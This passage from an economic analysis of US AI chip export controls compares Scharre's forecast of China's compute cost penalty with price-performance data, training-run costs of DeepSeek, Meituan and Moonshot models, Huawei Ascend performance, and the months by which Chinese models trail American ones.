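Price assumptions can matter just as much. Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip, but published prices for the H100 range from $25,000 to $44,000. The table shows the doubling time between the H100 in 2022 and the B300 in 2025, with the B300 priced at $43,000.

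| Measure of speed | H100 at $25,000 | H100 at $34,000 | H100 at $44,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, including the B300's 4-bit speed | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 8-bit speed | 5.4 years | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These figures cover only two chips and three years, so they are much noisier than a trend based on all sales. But they show that small changes in the inputs can produce a doubling time anywhere in Scharre's range, or well outside it.

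Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, because neither company sold its chips to outside buyers during the period. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a version of the B300. A Chinese developer's penalty would therefore be 2.5 times as high when compared with Google as when compared with a company that buys from Nvidia.

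### Projected and actual training runs

Scharre expected the first training run above 10^26 operations in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million. The first such model in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released a year later, in February 2025. The table compares his projections with the largest runs on record. The tapered column shows his alternative projection, in which cost growth gradually slows, and its values for 2025 and 2026 are interpolated.

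| Year | Projected compute (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Projected cost | Projected cost, tapered | Highest estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26 | below 10^26 | $280 million | $220 million | – |
| 2025 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | $660 million | $410 million | – |
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | $1.5 billion | $710 million | $400–500 million |

The largest known training run is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used two thirds of the compute Scharre projected for that year, which is close for a three-year extrapolation. Between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew roughly fourfold a year. Grok 4 falls much further short of the projection for 2026, but the leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and some have probably trained larger models without disclosing it.

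Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026, that record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to $400–500 million if GPT-4 cost $40–50 million. The record has therefore doubled only about once a year, which is closer to Scharre's tapered projection than to his main one.

Most estimates of the trend show faster growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found growth of 2.4-fold a year, and Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found about 2.8-fold. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold. At that rate, starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, the record training cost would have reached about $2.6 billion by July 2026. Either the database is missing the most expensive runs or the growth in cost has slowed, or probably both.

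A shortage of hardware doesn't explain why known training runs fell behind Scharre's projection. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, almost three times Scharre's projection for 2025. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, the rate Scharre assumed for training compute.

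Developers seem to have used the capacity for other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies put a lot of their compute into experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that a developer should get the algorithm right before committing to a long, expensive training run.

Total spending on compute has grown far more than the record cost of a single training run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The most expensive run on record would be about 1% of that annual rate. Scharre put the most a private company could spend on training at roughly $20 billion a year. Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers, but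 it still suggests that his limit was too low.

A Chinese competitor would face the cost penalty on experiments and serving customers as well as on the final training run. At a penalty of 3.4 times, buying as much computing as Anthropic does would cost $136 billion a year, $96 billion more than Anthropic pays. For the most expensive training run on record, the gap would be little more than $1 billion.

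### When Chinese chips improve too

A buyer limited to the same chip falls further behind as better chips are released. In early 2024, Nvidia's H100 offered 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as its H20, measured by TPP. By the third quarter of 2025, the GB300 offered 7.3 times as much as the H20, whose performance and price in Epoch AI's data had not changed.

Chinese developers can also buy Huawei's chips, which do improve. Both sides' progress fits into one formula:

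penalty = starting penalty × 2^(years × (1/T_US − 1/T_China))

T_US and T_China are the doubling times of price-performance for each side. The penalty stays constant if they are equal and grows exponentially if China's is longer. If American price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and Chinese every 4.3, the penalty grows by 1/1.7 − 1/4.3 = 0.356 doublings per year, so it doubles every 2.8 years. Starting from 3.4 in 2026, the ratio between the B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic, it would reach 9.1 in 2030.

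The 4.3-year doubling time comes from Huawei's recent record. In Epoch AI's sales data, the Ascend 910B, from 2022, costs $15,000 and has 0.35 times the computing power of an H100. The 910C, which Huawei sold in quantity by 2025, costs $20,000 and has 0.77 times the computing power of an H100. Computing power per dollar therefore rose 1.6-fold in about three years. The next table shows the penalty in 2030 for other combinations.

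| Doubling time of Chinese price-performance | American: 1.7 years | American: 2.1 years | American: 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 year | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 years | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.6 years | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 4.3 years | 9.1 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| No improvement | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Huawei's plans make the top row plausible, though its pricing could matter as much as its engineering. If Huawei doubled the speed of its chips in late 2027 and again in late 2028, as it plans, and kept the price at $20,000, their price-performance would double every year. But if prices rose in proportion to the silicon in each chip, price-performance would improve only through the 20% gain in density that Epoch AI expects, and would take about 7.6 years to double.

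Even the past rate of improvement in Huawei's price-performance is uncertain, because it depends on how speed is measured. From the 910C to the 950DT, speed rises by about a third in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.7-fold in 4-bit. TPP, which weights speed by bit length, falls by a third because the 910C scores higher in 16-bit arithmetic than the 950DT does in any format. If both chips are priced at $20,000, price-performance changes by the same proportions.

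Under the formula, if American chips stopped improving in 2031 and Chinese chips kept improving at their recent rate, the penalty would halve every 4.3 years from then on. Scharre's plateau of 38 assumes that the restricted side stays at its 2020 level even after frontier chips stop improving, which is hard to believe. China would keep catching up until it reached the same physical limits.

### When compute growth does affect the penalty

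The cancellation requires that the price of a chip doesn't depend on how much computation developers want to buy, which is a poor assumption when chips are scarce. Suppose Chinese developers increase their spending 3.5-fold in a year, in line with the growth in frontier training costs, while the computing power on sale to them grows 2.5-fold. The average price of computation must rise by 40% (3.5 ÷ 2.5), however good the new chips are. If the American price falls by a third in the same year, as the 49% trend implies, the penalty doubles. If Chinese spending grew only 2.5-fold, the price would stay flat and the penalty would rise by half.

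The tripling of H200 server prices in China shows that an effect of this size is possible. American buyers also face shortages, since demand for AI chips still exceeds supply (Epoch AI). If scarcity raised prices by the same proportion in both countries, the penalty would again be unchanged, but it probably raises them more in China, where the export controls and Beijing's import limits both reduce supply.

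Compute growth also affects the penalty when the growth comes from better chips, because these improve price-performance only for the developer that can buy them. The other two sources of growth that Epoch AI names, more chips and longer runs, change the size of the run for both developers.

Suppose spending grows 3.5-fold a year and hardware improvement accounts for the rest of the growth in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, chips improve by 43% a year, and a developer cut off for five years pays 6 times as much as its rivals. If compute grows sixfold, chips improve by 71% a year and the developer pays 15 times as much. If it grows fourfold, the developer pays twice as much. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for compute growth therefore changes this cost gap greatly if the uncertainty is about hardware, but not at all if it is about spending.

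If a developer's chips never get faster, it has to connect more of them for each larger training run, which can lower utilisation and so raise the penalty. Neither Scharre's formula nor the two-sided one includes this effect.

### Which uncertainties are largest

Each row of the last table changes one assumption in the central case, and the rows are ranked by how much that changes the penalty in 2030. In the central case, the penalty is 3.4 and a frontier run costs $500 million in 2026. Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years in the United States and every 2.6 years in China, and training compute grows fourfold a year, as it did between GPT-4 and Grok 4. These assumptions give a penalty of 6.0 and a dollar gap of $125 billion in 2030.

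| Assumption | Range | Penalty in 2030 | Dollar gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese price-performance | Doubles every year to never improves | 1.1–17 | $2–410 billion |
| Starting penalty in 2026 | 1.3–4.5 | 2.3–7.9 | $32–173 billion |
| Scarcity in China | None to a threefold price rise | 6.0–18 | $125–424 billion |
| American price-performance | Doubles every 2.3 to 1.4 years | 3.9–8.5 | $112–132 billion |
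| Growth in training compute | 2.5- to 5-fold a year | 6.0 | $19–305 billion |
| Cost of a frontier run in 2026 | $400 million to $1.5 billion | 6.0 | $100–374 billion |

The pace of Chinese hardware progress is the largest source of uncertainty in both the penalty and the dollar gap, partly because its assumed range is so wide. If that range is narrowed to doubling times of 1.7 to 4.3 years, the penalty in 2030 is between 3.4 and 9.1, a narrower range than uncertainty about the starting penalty alone produces. Growth in training compute then becomes the largest uncertainty for the dollar gap. The American hardware trend, which determines the result of Scharre's projection, has only a moderate effect on the penalty and hardly any on the dollar gap.

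The number format affects several of these uncertainties at once, so they aren't independent. The central case uses TPP, which counts the B300's 4-bit speed. For a developer who trains in 8-bit, the starting penalty is 2.5 instead of 3.4, and American price-performance doubles every 2.6 years instead of 1.7. With Chinese price-performance also doubling every 2.6 years, the penalty in 2030 is still 2.5, less than half the central estimate.

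## What Chinese developers have paid and which chips they have used

The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. The run was cheap because it needed little computation, and DeepSeek used chips nearly as good as those of its American rivals. Many commentators nonetheless took the low cost as evidence that the export controls had failed. Later Chinese models are a better test of the forecasts, because their developers had to rely more on Chinese, smuggled or rented chips.

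### What the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 includes

DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours of the final run by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million H800-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which tabulates published training runs, lists 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek's V3, so the run took about 57 days. Buying those chips at the H100's launch price would have cost $70 million, more than twelve times the published training cost. DeepSeek wrote that the published cost excludes earlier research and experiments, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out.

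Estimates of what DeepSeek owned vary widely. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an early 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and $1.63 billion of servers. Because 30,000 of those chips were the much weaker H20, the total, including another 10,000 older A100s, comes to about 28,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic.

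Leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting suggest that DeepSeek had fewer chips than SemiAnalysis estimated. The minutes put its computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries. Either SemiAnalysis's estimate was far too high, or it included chips that High-Flyer kept for itself. Even 10,000 H100s would have cost $340 million.

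DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in that funding round, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. It would be unlikely to need that much if it could stay competitive by spending $5.6 million per model.

### Why V3 is not evidence of cheaper computation

V3's low price doesn't mean that DeepSeek's cost penalty was below 1. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many GPU-hours. The table adds each model's training compute, using the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. A token is a short piece of text, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

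| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Operations per GPU-hour | 1.18 × 10^18 | 1.18 × 10^18 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.6 million | $62 million |

DeepSeek and Meta got the same amount of computation from an hour of GPU time. DeepSeek saved money because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also trained in 8-bit, which can be twice as fast as 16-bit, but it only matched Meta's rate. It may have lost some speed elsewhere, perhaps to the H800's slower links or to the more complicated model.

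American developers have also trained models cheaply. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which would cost $4.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours to within about 10%, and concludes that the model is consistent with earlier scaling laws.

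Scharre's formula gives a cost penalty of a factor of about 5 for the end of 2024. DeepSeek's penalty was close to 1, because the H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. According to CSIS, the officials who wrote the 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would take years to design a compliant alternative. But Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion over the following year, though not all of that was for AI chips. Nvidia also helped DeepSeek use its H800s efficiently, according to a lawmaker's letter described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

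### Costs and compute of later models

Other published costs from Chinese developers mostly cover a single stage of training. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on turning V3 into its reasoning model R1, according to Hugging Face. MiniMax spent $530,000 on the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, which used 512 H800s for three weeks. That works out at $2.05 per GPU-hour, almost the same rate that DeepSeek assumed.

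For larger models, the numbers of active parameters and training tokens give a rough estimate of compute. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has both numbers for the two versions of its next major model, Pro and Flash. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) has them for LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and for Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used to train K3, so Cunningham assumes that it used as many tokens as LongCat. The last column applies V3's cost per operation, as if every developer had rented H800s at $2 an hour.

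| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $16 million |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | $37 million |

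Even K3, the largest of these, used only about as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2022, and less than a twentieth as much as Grok 4. Because none of these runs came near the frontier in compute, they cannot directly test Scharre's claim that controls would price restricted developers out of frontier training. They are consistent with it, but they also show that a developer can avoid much of the dollar gap by designing models that need less compute.

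Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a development programme, with the rest going to experiments, smaller test models and post-training. On that estimate, K3's whole programme would have used at least $185 million of compute at V3's rate.

### Which chips DeepSeek has used

Developers have documented the hardware used for some training runs, but for others the only evidence is a company announcement, a leak or unnamed sources.

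| Work | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full training | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Documented by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek's failed run, 2025 | Huawei Ascend | Unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek-V4, main training | Nvidia Blackwell | Unnamed US official |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, part of training | Huawei Ascend | Claimed by Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training by a Shenzhen institute | Ascend 910C | Documented by the institute |
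| DeepSeek's Huawei allocation | About 16,000 Ascends | Leaked transcript |
| LongCat-2.0, full training | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Claimed by Meituan |
| DeepSeek-V5, planned | Ascend 950 | Unnamed industry sources |

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Beijing had urged, and had failed even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running finished models).

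DeepSeek then reportedly obtained newer Nvidia chips than it could legally buy. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* puts the number in the thousands. A senior US official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), published two months before V4's release. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips, according to Virginia Business.

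A few thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have been enough to train V4-Pro. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, could in theory train a model the size of K3 in about five days. V4-Pro needed roughly 40% as much compute, so by the same estimate 2,000 GB300s could have trained it in about 50 days.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it did not say which chips it had used to train the model. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its Ascend chips for part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Flash accounts for only about a fifth of the two V4 models' combined pre-training compute, so even if Ascends had done all of Flash's pre-training, the other four fifths would have run on other chips. Huawei also did not say which stage of training it meant. It may have meant post-training, in which developers refine a model after its main run.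 Much of that work resembles inference, since it often involves having the model generate and score large numbers of answers.

DeepSeek's paper on V4 describes one technique that sped up inference by a factor of 1.5 to 1.73 in tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's engineers also described their work on V4 as adaptation for inference, and that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. The unnamed official's account and Huawei's claim can therefore both be true, and DeepSeek probably did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia hardware.

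DeepSeek now reportedly plans to move the main training run to Huawei chips as well, training V5 on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's industry sources for the plan to use Ascends. So far, the firmest evidence of DeepSeek's use of Ascends is for inference. In December 2026, it released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

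### How well Ascend chips train large models

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, rather than DeepSeek, carried out the best-documented training of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the institute post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. With openly available software, the chips reached only 11.67% of their peak speed. Moving data between chips took about half of the working time, and the model's sparse attention left much of the arithmetic hardware idle. The institute raised the speed to 34.22% of peak by reorganising the work and rewriting the slowest routines.

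If a developer's American rivals run at 40%, the first figure would multiply its cost penalty by 3.4 and the second by only 1.2. Much of Huawei's disadvantage on a new model can therefore come from software that engineers can improve. But the Shenzhen cluster had only about 1,000 chips, according to a city government claim reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Pre-training needs many more, and Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training at the time, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

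DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given a less favourable comparison for Huawei's chips in general. In the leaked transcript of the investor meeting, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300, that ratio translates into a cost penalty of 2:

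4 × $20,000 ÷ $40,000 = 2

Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but not for training. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 has about five times the raw speed of a 950DT, but does eight to ten times as much training once communication delays, failures and restarts are included. With that ratio, the same formula gives a penalty of 4 to 5, compared with the central figure of 3 for Huawei's newest chips. The lower figure allowed only for a modest difference in utilisation on single operations.

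The real figure may lie between the two. The Shenzhen result suggests that careful tuning can bring the utilisation of Ascend chips close to what is usual for Nvidia chips, but utilisation doesn't include the time a large cluster loses to failures.

### Meituan's 50,000 domestic accelerators

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips (The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). If true, this is the largest known training run on Chinese hardware. Baidu had earlier continued training an existing model on just over 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and Ant Group had trained on a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face.

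The description Meituan published with LongCat-2.0 calls the hardware "AI ASIC superpods" without naming the chip. It reports that training took millions of accelerator-days and never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Cunningham infers the chip from Meituan's remark that it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and points to the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes.

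Cunningham's estimate of LongCat's training compute is consistent with Meituan's account. At 30% utilisation, and allowing for lost time, the run would have needed about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan hasn't published the run's actual duration, utilisation or failure rate, and nobody outside the company has verified the run.

By a rough estimate, Meituan would have paid about 2.1 times as much to train LongCat as a developer with H800s would have paid for the same computation. Based on Epoch AI's sales data, a 910B costs $15,000, or $0.44 an hour over a working life of 3.9 years, so LongCat's 41 million chip-hours would cost about $18 million. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, the same computation would take 8.5 million H800-hours, which would cost about $8.5 million at the H100's launch price.

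American developers had better chips than the H800 by then. A B300 offers 2.1 times the 8-bit speed per dollar of an H100, so Meituan's penalty would be about 4.5 compared with a B300 buyer who reached the same share of peak speed. This agrees with the range of 4 to 5 that Cunningham gets by adjusting Liang's ratio, but doesn't independently confirm it, because both figures depend on Cunningham's assumptions and on uncertain Ascend prices.

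The run also doesn't show that China could replace the cluster using only its own factories. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Meituan's "domestic" chips may contain similar foreign parts.

### Rental prices and smuggling premiums

In 2024, Nvidia's A100 was cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The Financial Times reported in September that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, or $0.75 per chip, compared with about $10, or $1.25 per chip, at small American ones.

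This implies a cost penalty of 0.6, but an American developer could rent an H100 instead of an A100. An H100 does 3.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so at $2 an hour it does an A100-hour's work for $0.63. The Chinese customer's penalty was therefore about 1.2, or 2.4 if the American trained in 8-bit. Scharre's formula gives a penalty between 3.7 and 5.2 during 2024. Rental prices give a lower penalty mainly because A100s had lost value since 2020, which the formula doesn't account for.

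Old chips can be cheap to rent even when new ones are scarce. Chinese companies bought large numbers of A100s and A800s while they were legal, and an owner who has already paid for a chip gains by renting it out at any price above its running costs. At Chinese electricity prices, even a chip that draws 1,000 watts costs only 6 cents an hour to power. Many of these chips are also of little use for frontier training, which needs tens of thousands of fast chips linked together, so a surplus of small A100 clusters does not relieve a shortage of large Blackwell clusters.

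Purchase prices in China show this difference between old and new chips. Eight H200s would normally cost $320,000 to $440,000, based on the $40,000 to $55,000 per chip that IFP cites. In October 2026, the asking price on the mainland was about $850,000, roughly two to three times as much.

A year earlier, the mainland price had been roughly $280,000, about a third as high. The H200 was not yet legal to export to China, so these machines were smuggled, and they apparently sold at a small discount. The discount is surprising but consistent with the low A100 rents of 2024. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily expensive when enough of them get through.

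Blackwell servers carried a much larger premium. In October 2026, sellers were asking 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for one. IFP's and ChinaTalk's prices together suggest that a B300 server normally costs around $530,000, so if the asking price was for an ordinary server with eight chips, it was about five times the normal price. At the asking price, computation would cost at least as much as it does on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's reported Blackwells probably cost much less, because it was already using them in 2025.

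DeepSeek's prices also suggest that computing power was short. It charged up to twelve times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Baptista. Pro has fewer than four times as many active parameters as Flash, so the extra computation explains only part of the price difference. DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei had delivered enough Ascend 950 systems.

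### The cost of renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could avoid these premiums by renting chips in another country. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a biology study that details its computing costs, assumes $2.00 per GPU-hour, close to that year's median on-demand price for the chip it used. A Chinese company that rents at the market rate pays the same as an American company that also rents, so its cost penalty is 1.

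The penalty is higher when the comparison is with an American company that owns its chips, but it is probably still below 2. An H100 bought at its launch price costs its owner about $1 an hour when spread over 3.9 years, and the owner must also pay for the rest of the server, networking, electricity and staff. Large customers on long leases also usually pay less than the on-demand price.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly one million H100-equivalents abroad, which would cost $18 billion a year at $2 an hour each. A few large companies probably rent most of this capacity. ByteDance leases a cluster from Oracle that was expected to reach 250,000 B300-equivalents. At that size, it could in theory complete a training run as large as Kimi K3's in about a day. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about seven weeks for the same run.

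The November 2026 rule could therefore raise some developers' costs sharply. If a company lost its rented Blackwells and had to train on Huawei's chips, its penalty would rise from 1–2 to 3–5, provided Huawei had enough chips to sell.

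## From a cost gap to a delay in capabilities

A tenfold cost penalty can mean a delay of 28 or 13 months, depending on how one defines the delay. A restricted developer that refuses to pay the penalty must wait about 28 months for better algorithms to bring the cost of training a once-frontier model back down to its original level. One that spends as much as its rivals and uses the same algorithms is about 13 months behind them at any moment. Chinese models have recently trailed the best American ones by roughly three to seven months, but this is weak evidence about the cost penalty because the gap also depends on budgets, copying and which models American companies release.

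### Waiting for better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. Scharre assumes that it doubles every 8.4 months, so the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year. The wait until this cancels a cost penalty is:

wait = 8.4 months × log₂(cost penalty)

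A tenfold cost penalty takes 3.3 halvings of training cost to cancel, or 28 months. This fits Scharre's conclusion that restricted developers would be "two to three years behind the frontier" if algorithms stay widely available. In his forecast, the penalty doubles every 2.1 years, so the wait grows by about four months each year, from 24 months for a frontier model from 2026 to 32 months for one from 2028. His uncertainty range for algorithmic progress is a doubling every 5.3 to 13 months, so a tenfold penalty could take between 18 and 43 months to cancel.

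Some of Scharre's dollar examples understate a restricted developer's later costs. He writes that a frontier model from 2026 would at first cost such a developer over $10 billion, and that algorithmic progress alone would cut this to around $50 million by 2030. At his own rate, four years of algorithmic progress cuts the cost about 52-fold, to roughly $210 million. Getting to $50 million also takes four years of hardware improvement, which his restricted developer doesn't have. His example for 2028 has the same error, and the cost after four years should be about $2.3 billion instead of $600 million.

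A developer could start earlier by accepting a higher price. If it were willing to pay three times the original cost, a tenfold penalty would delay it by only 15 months. A smaller penalty also shortens the delay. With a threefold penalty, a reasonable figure for 8-bit training on Huawei's newest chips, the cost would fall back to its original level after 13 months.

### Spending as much as the frontier

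Most developers don't wait for an old model to get cheap. They train the best model they can afford, and the more useful question is how far behind that model is. The answer depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. On Scharre's inputs, frontier training compute doubles every 7.0 months, and the two trends combine as follows:

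doubling time of effective compute = 1 ÷ (1/7.0 + 1/8.4) = 3.8 months

lag = 3.8 months × log₂(cost penalty)

A developer facing a tenfold cost penalty can buy a tenth of the compute with the same budget. The frontier was at that level of effective compute about 13 months (3.3 doublings) ago. With a threefold penalty, the lag is 6 months.

| Growth in frontier training compute | Wait, penalty of 10 | Lag, penalty of 10 | Lag, penalty of 3 |
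|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 months | 28 months | 13 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 3.3-fold a year (Scharre) | 28 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 5-fold a year | 28 months | 11 months | 5 months |

Compute growth shortens the lag because the frontier takes less time to increase its effective compute tenfold. It doesn't affect the wait, which concerns a single model of fixed capability. The shorter lag doesn't help the restricted developer, which still has a tenth of its rivals' effective compute. If frontier training runs stopped growing, only algorithms would improve, and the lag would become as long as the wait.

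Faster algorithmic progress shortens both delays. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls four- to fivefold a year, though one of its intervals ranges from no improvement to a tenfold improvement. If the fall is fivefold a year, a tenfold penalty means a wait of 17 months and a lag of 10 months. Epoch AI thinks the fall could be tenfold a year or more, which would cut the wait to a year or less. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

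### How far behind Chinese models have been

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap has since narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models of any country have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of tasks that models can complete.

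*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out 29 days earlier. The result depends on the date of the comparison because the lag grows by a day every day without a new release.

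Inverting the lag formula gives the deficit in effective compute that each observed lag would imply. The last column uses faster growth, with training compute and algorithmic efficiency each rising fivefold a year.

| Models | Lag | Implied deficit, Scharre's rates | Implied deficit, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 average | 7 months | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4–7 months | 2.1–3.6 | 2.9–6.5 |
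| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3.1 months | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 5.8 months | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese developers are catching up. In Epoch AI's data for December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 9 points more than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The gap between closed and open-weight models has averaged 8 points since then, only slightly less. But the frontier seems to be moving faster. According to Epoch AI, it had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes seven months. If it now takes four, most of the apparent catching up comes from faster American progress.

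### Why the lag is a poor measure of the cost penalty

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon faces no export controls and designs its own AI chips. If a six-month lag can arise without any cost penalty, we can't infer the size of the Chinese penalty from a three-month Chinese lag.

The formula assumes that both developers spend the same, but in 2025 Chinese companies together were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. A seven-month lag implies a 3.6-fold deficit in effective compute. If individual developers' budgets also differed fourfold, the spending difference would explain the whole deficit, and the cost penalty would be 0.9 (3.6 divided by 4), which means no penalty. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with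 "far, far fewer resources", so the budget difference for some developers may be much larger than fourfold.

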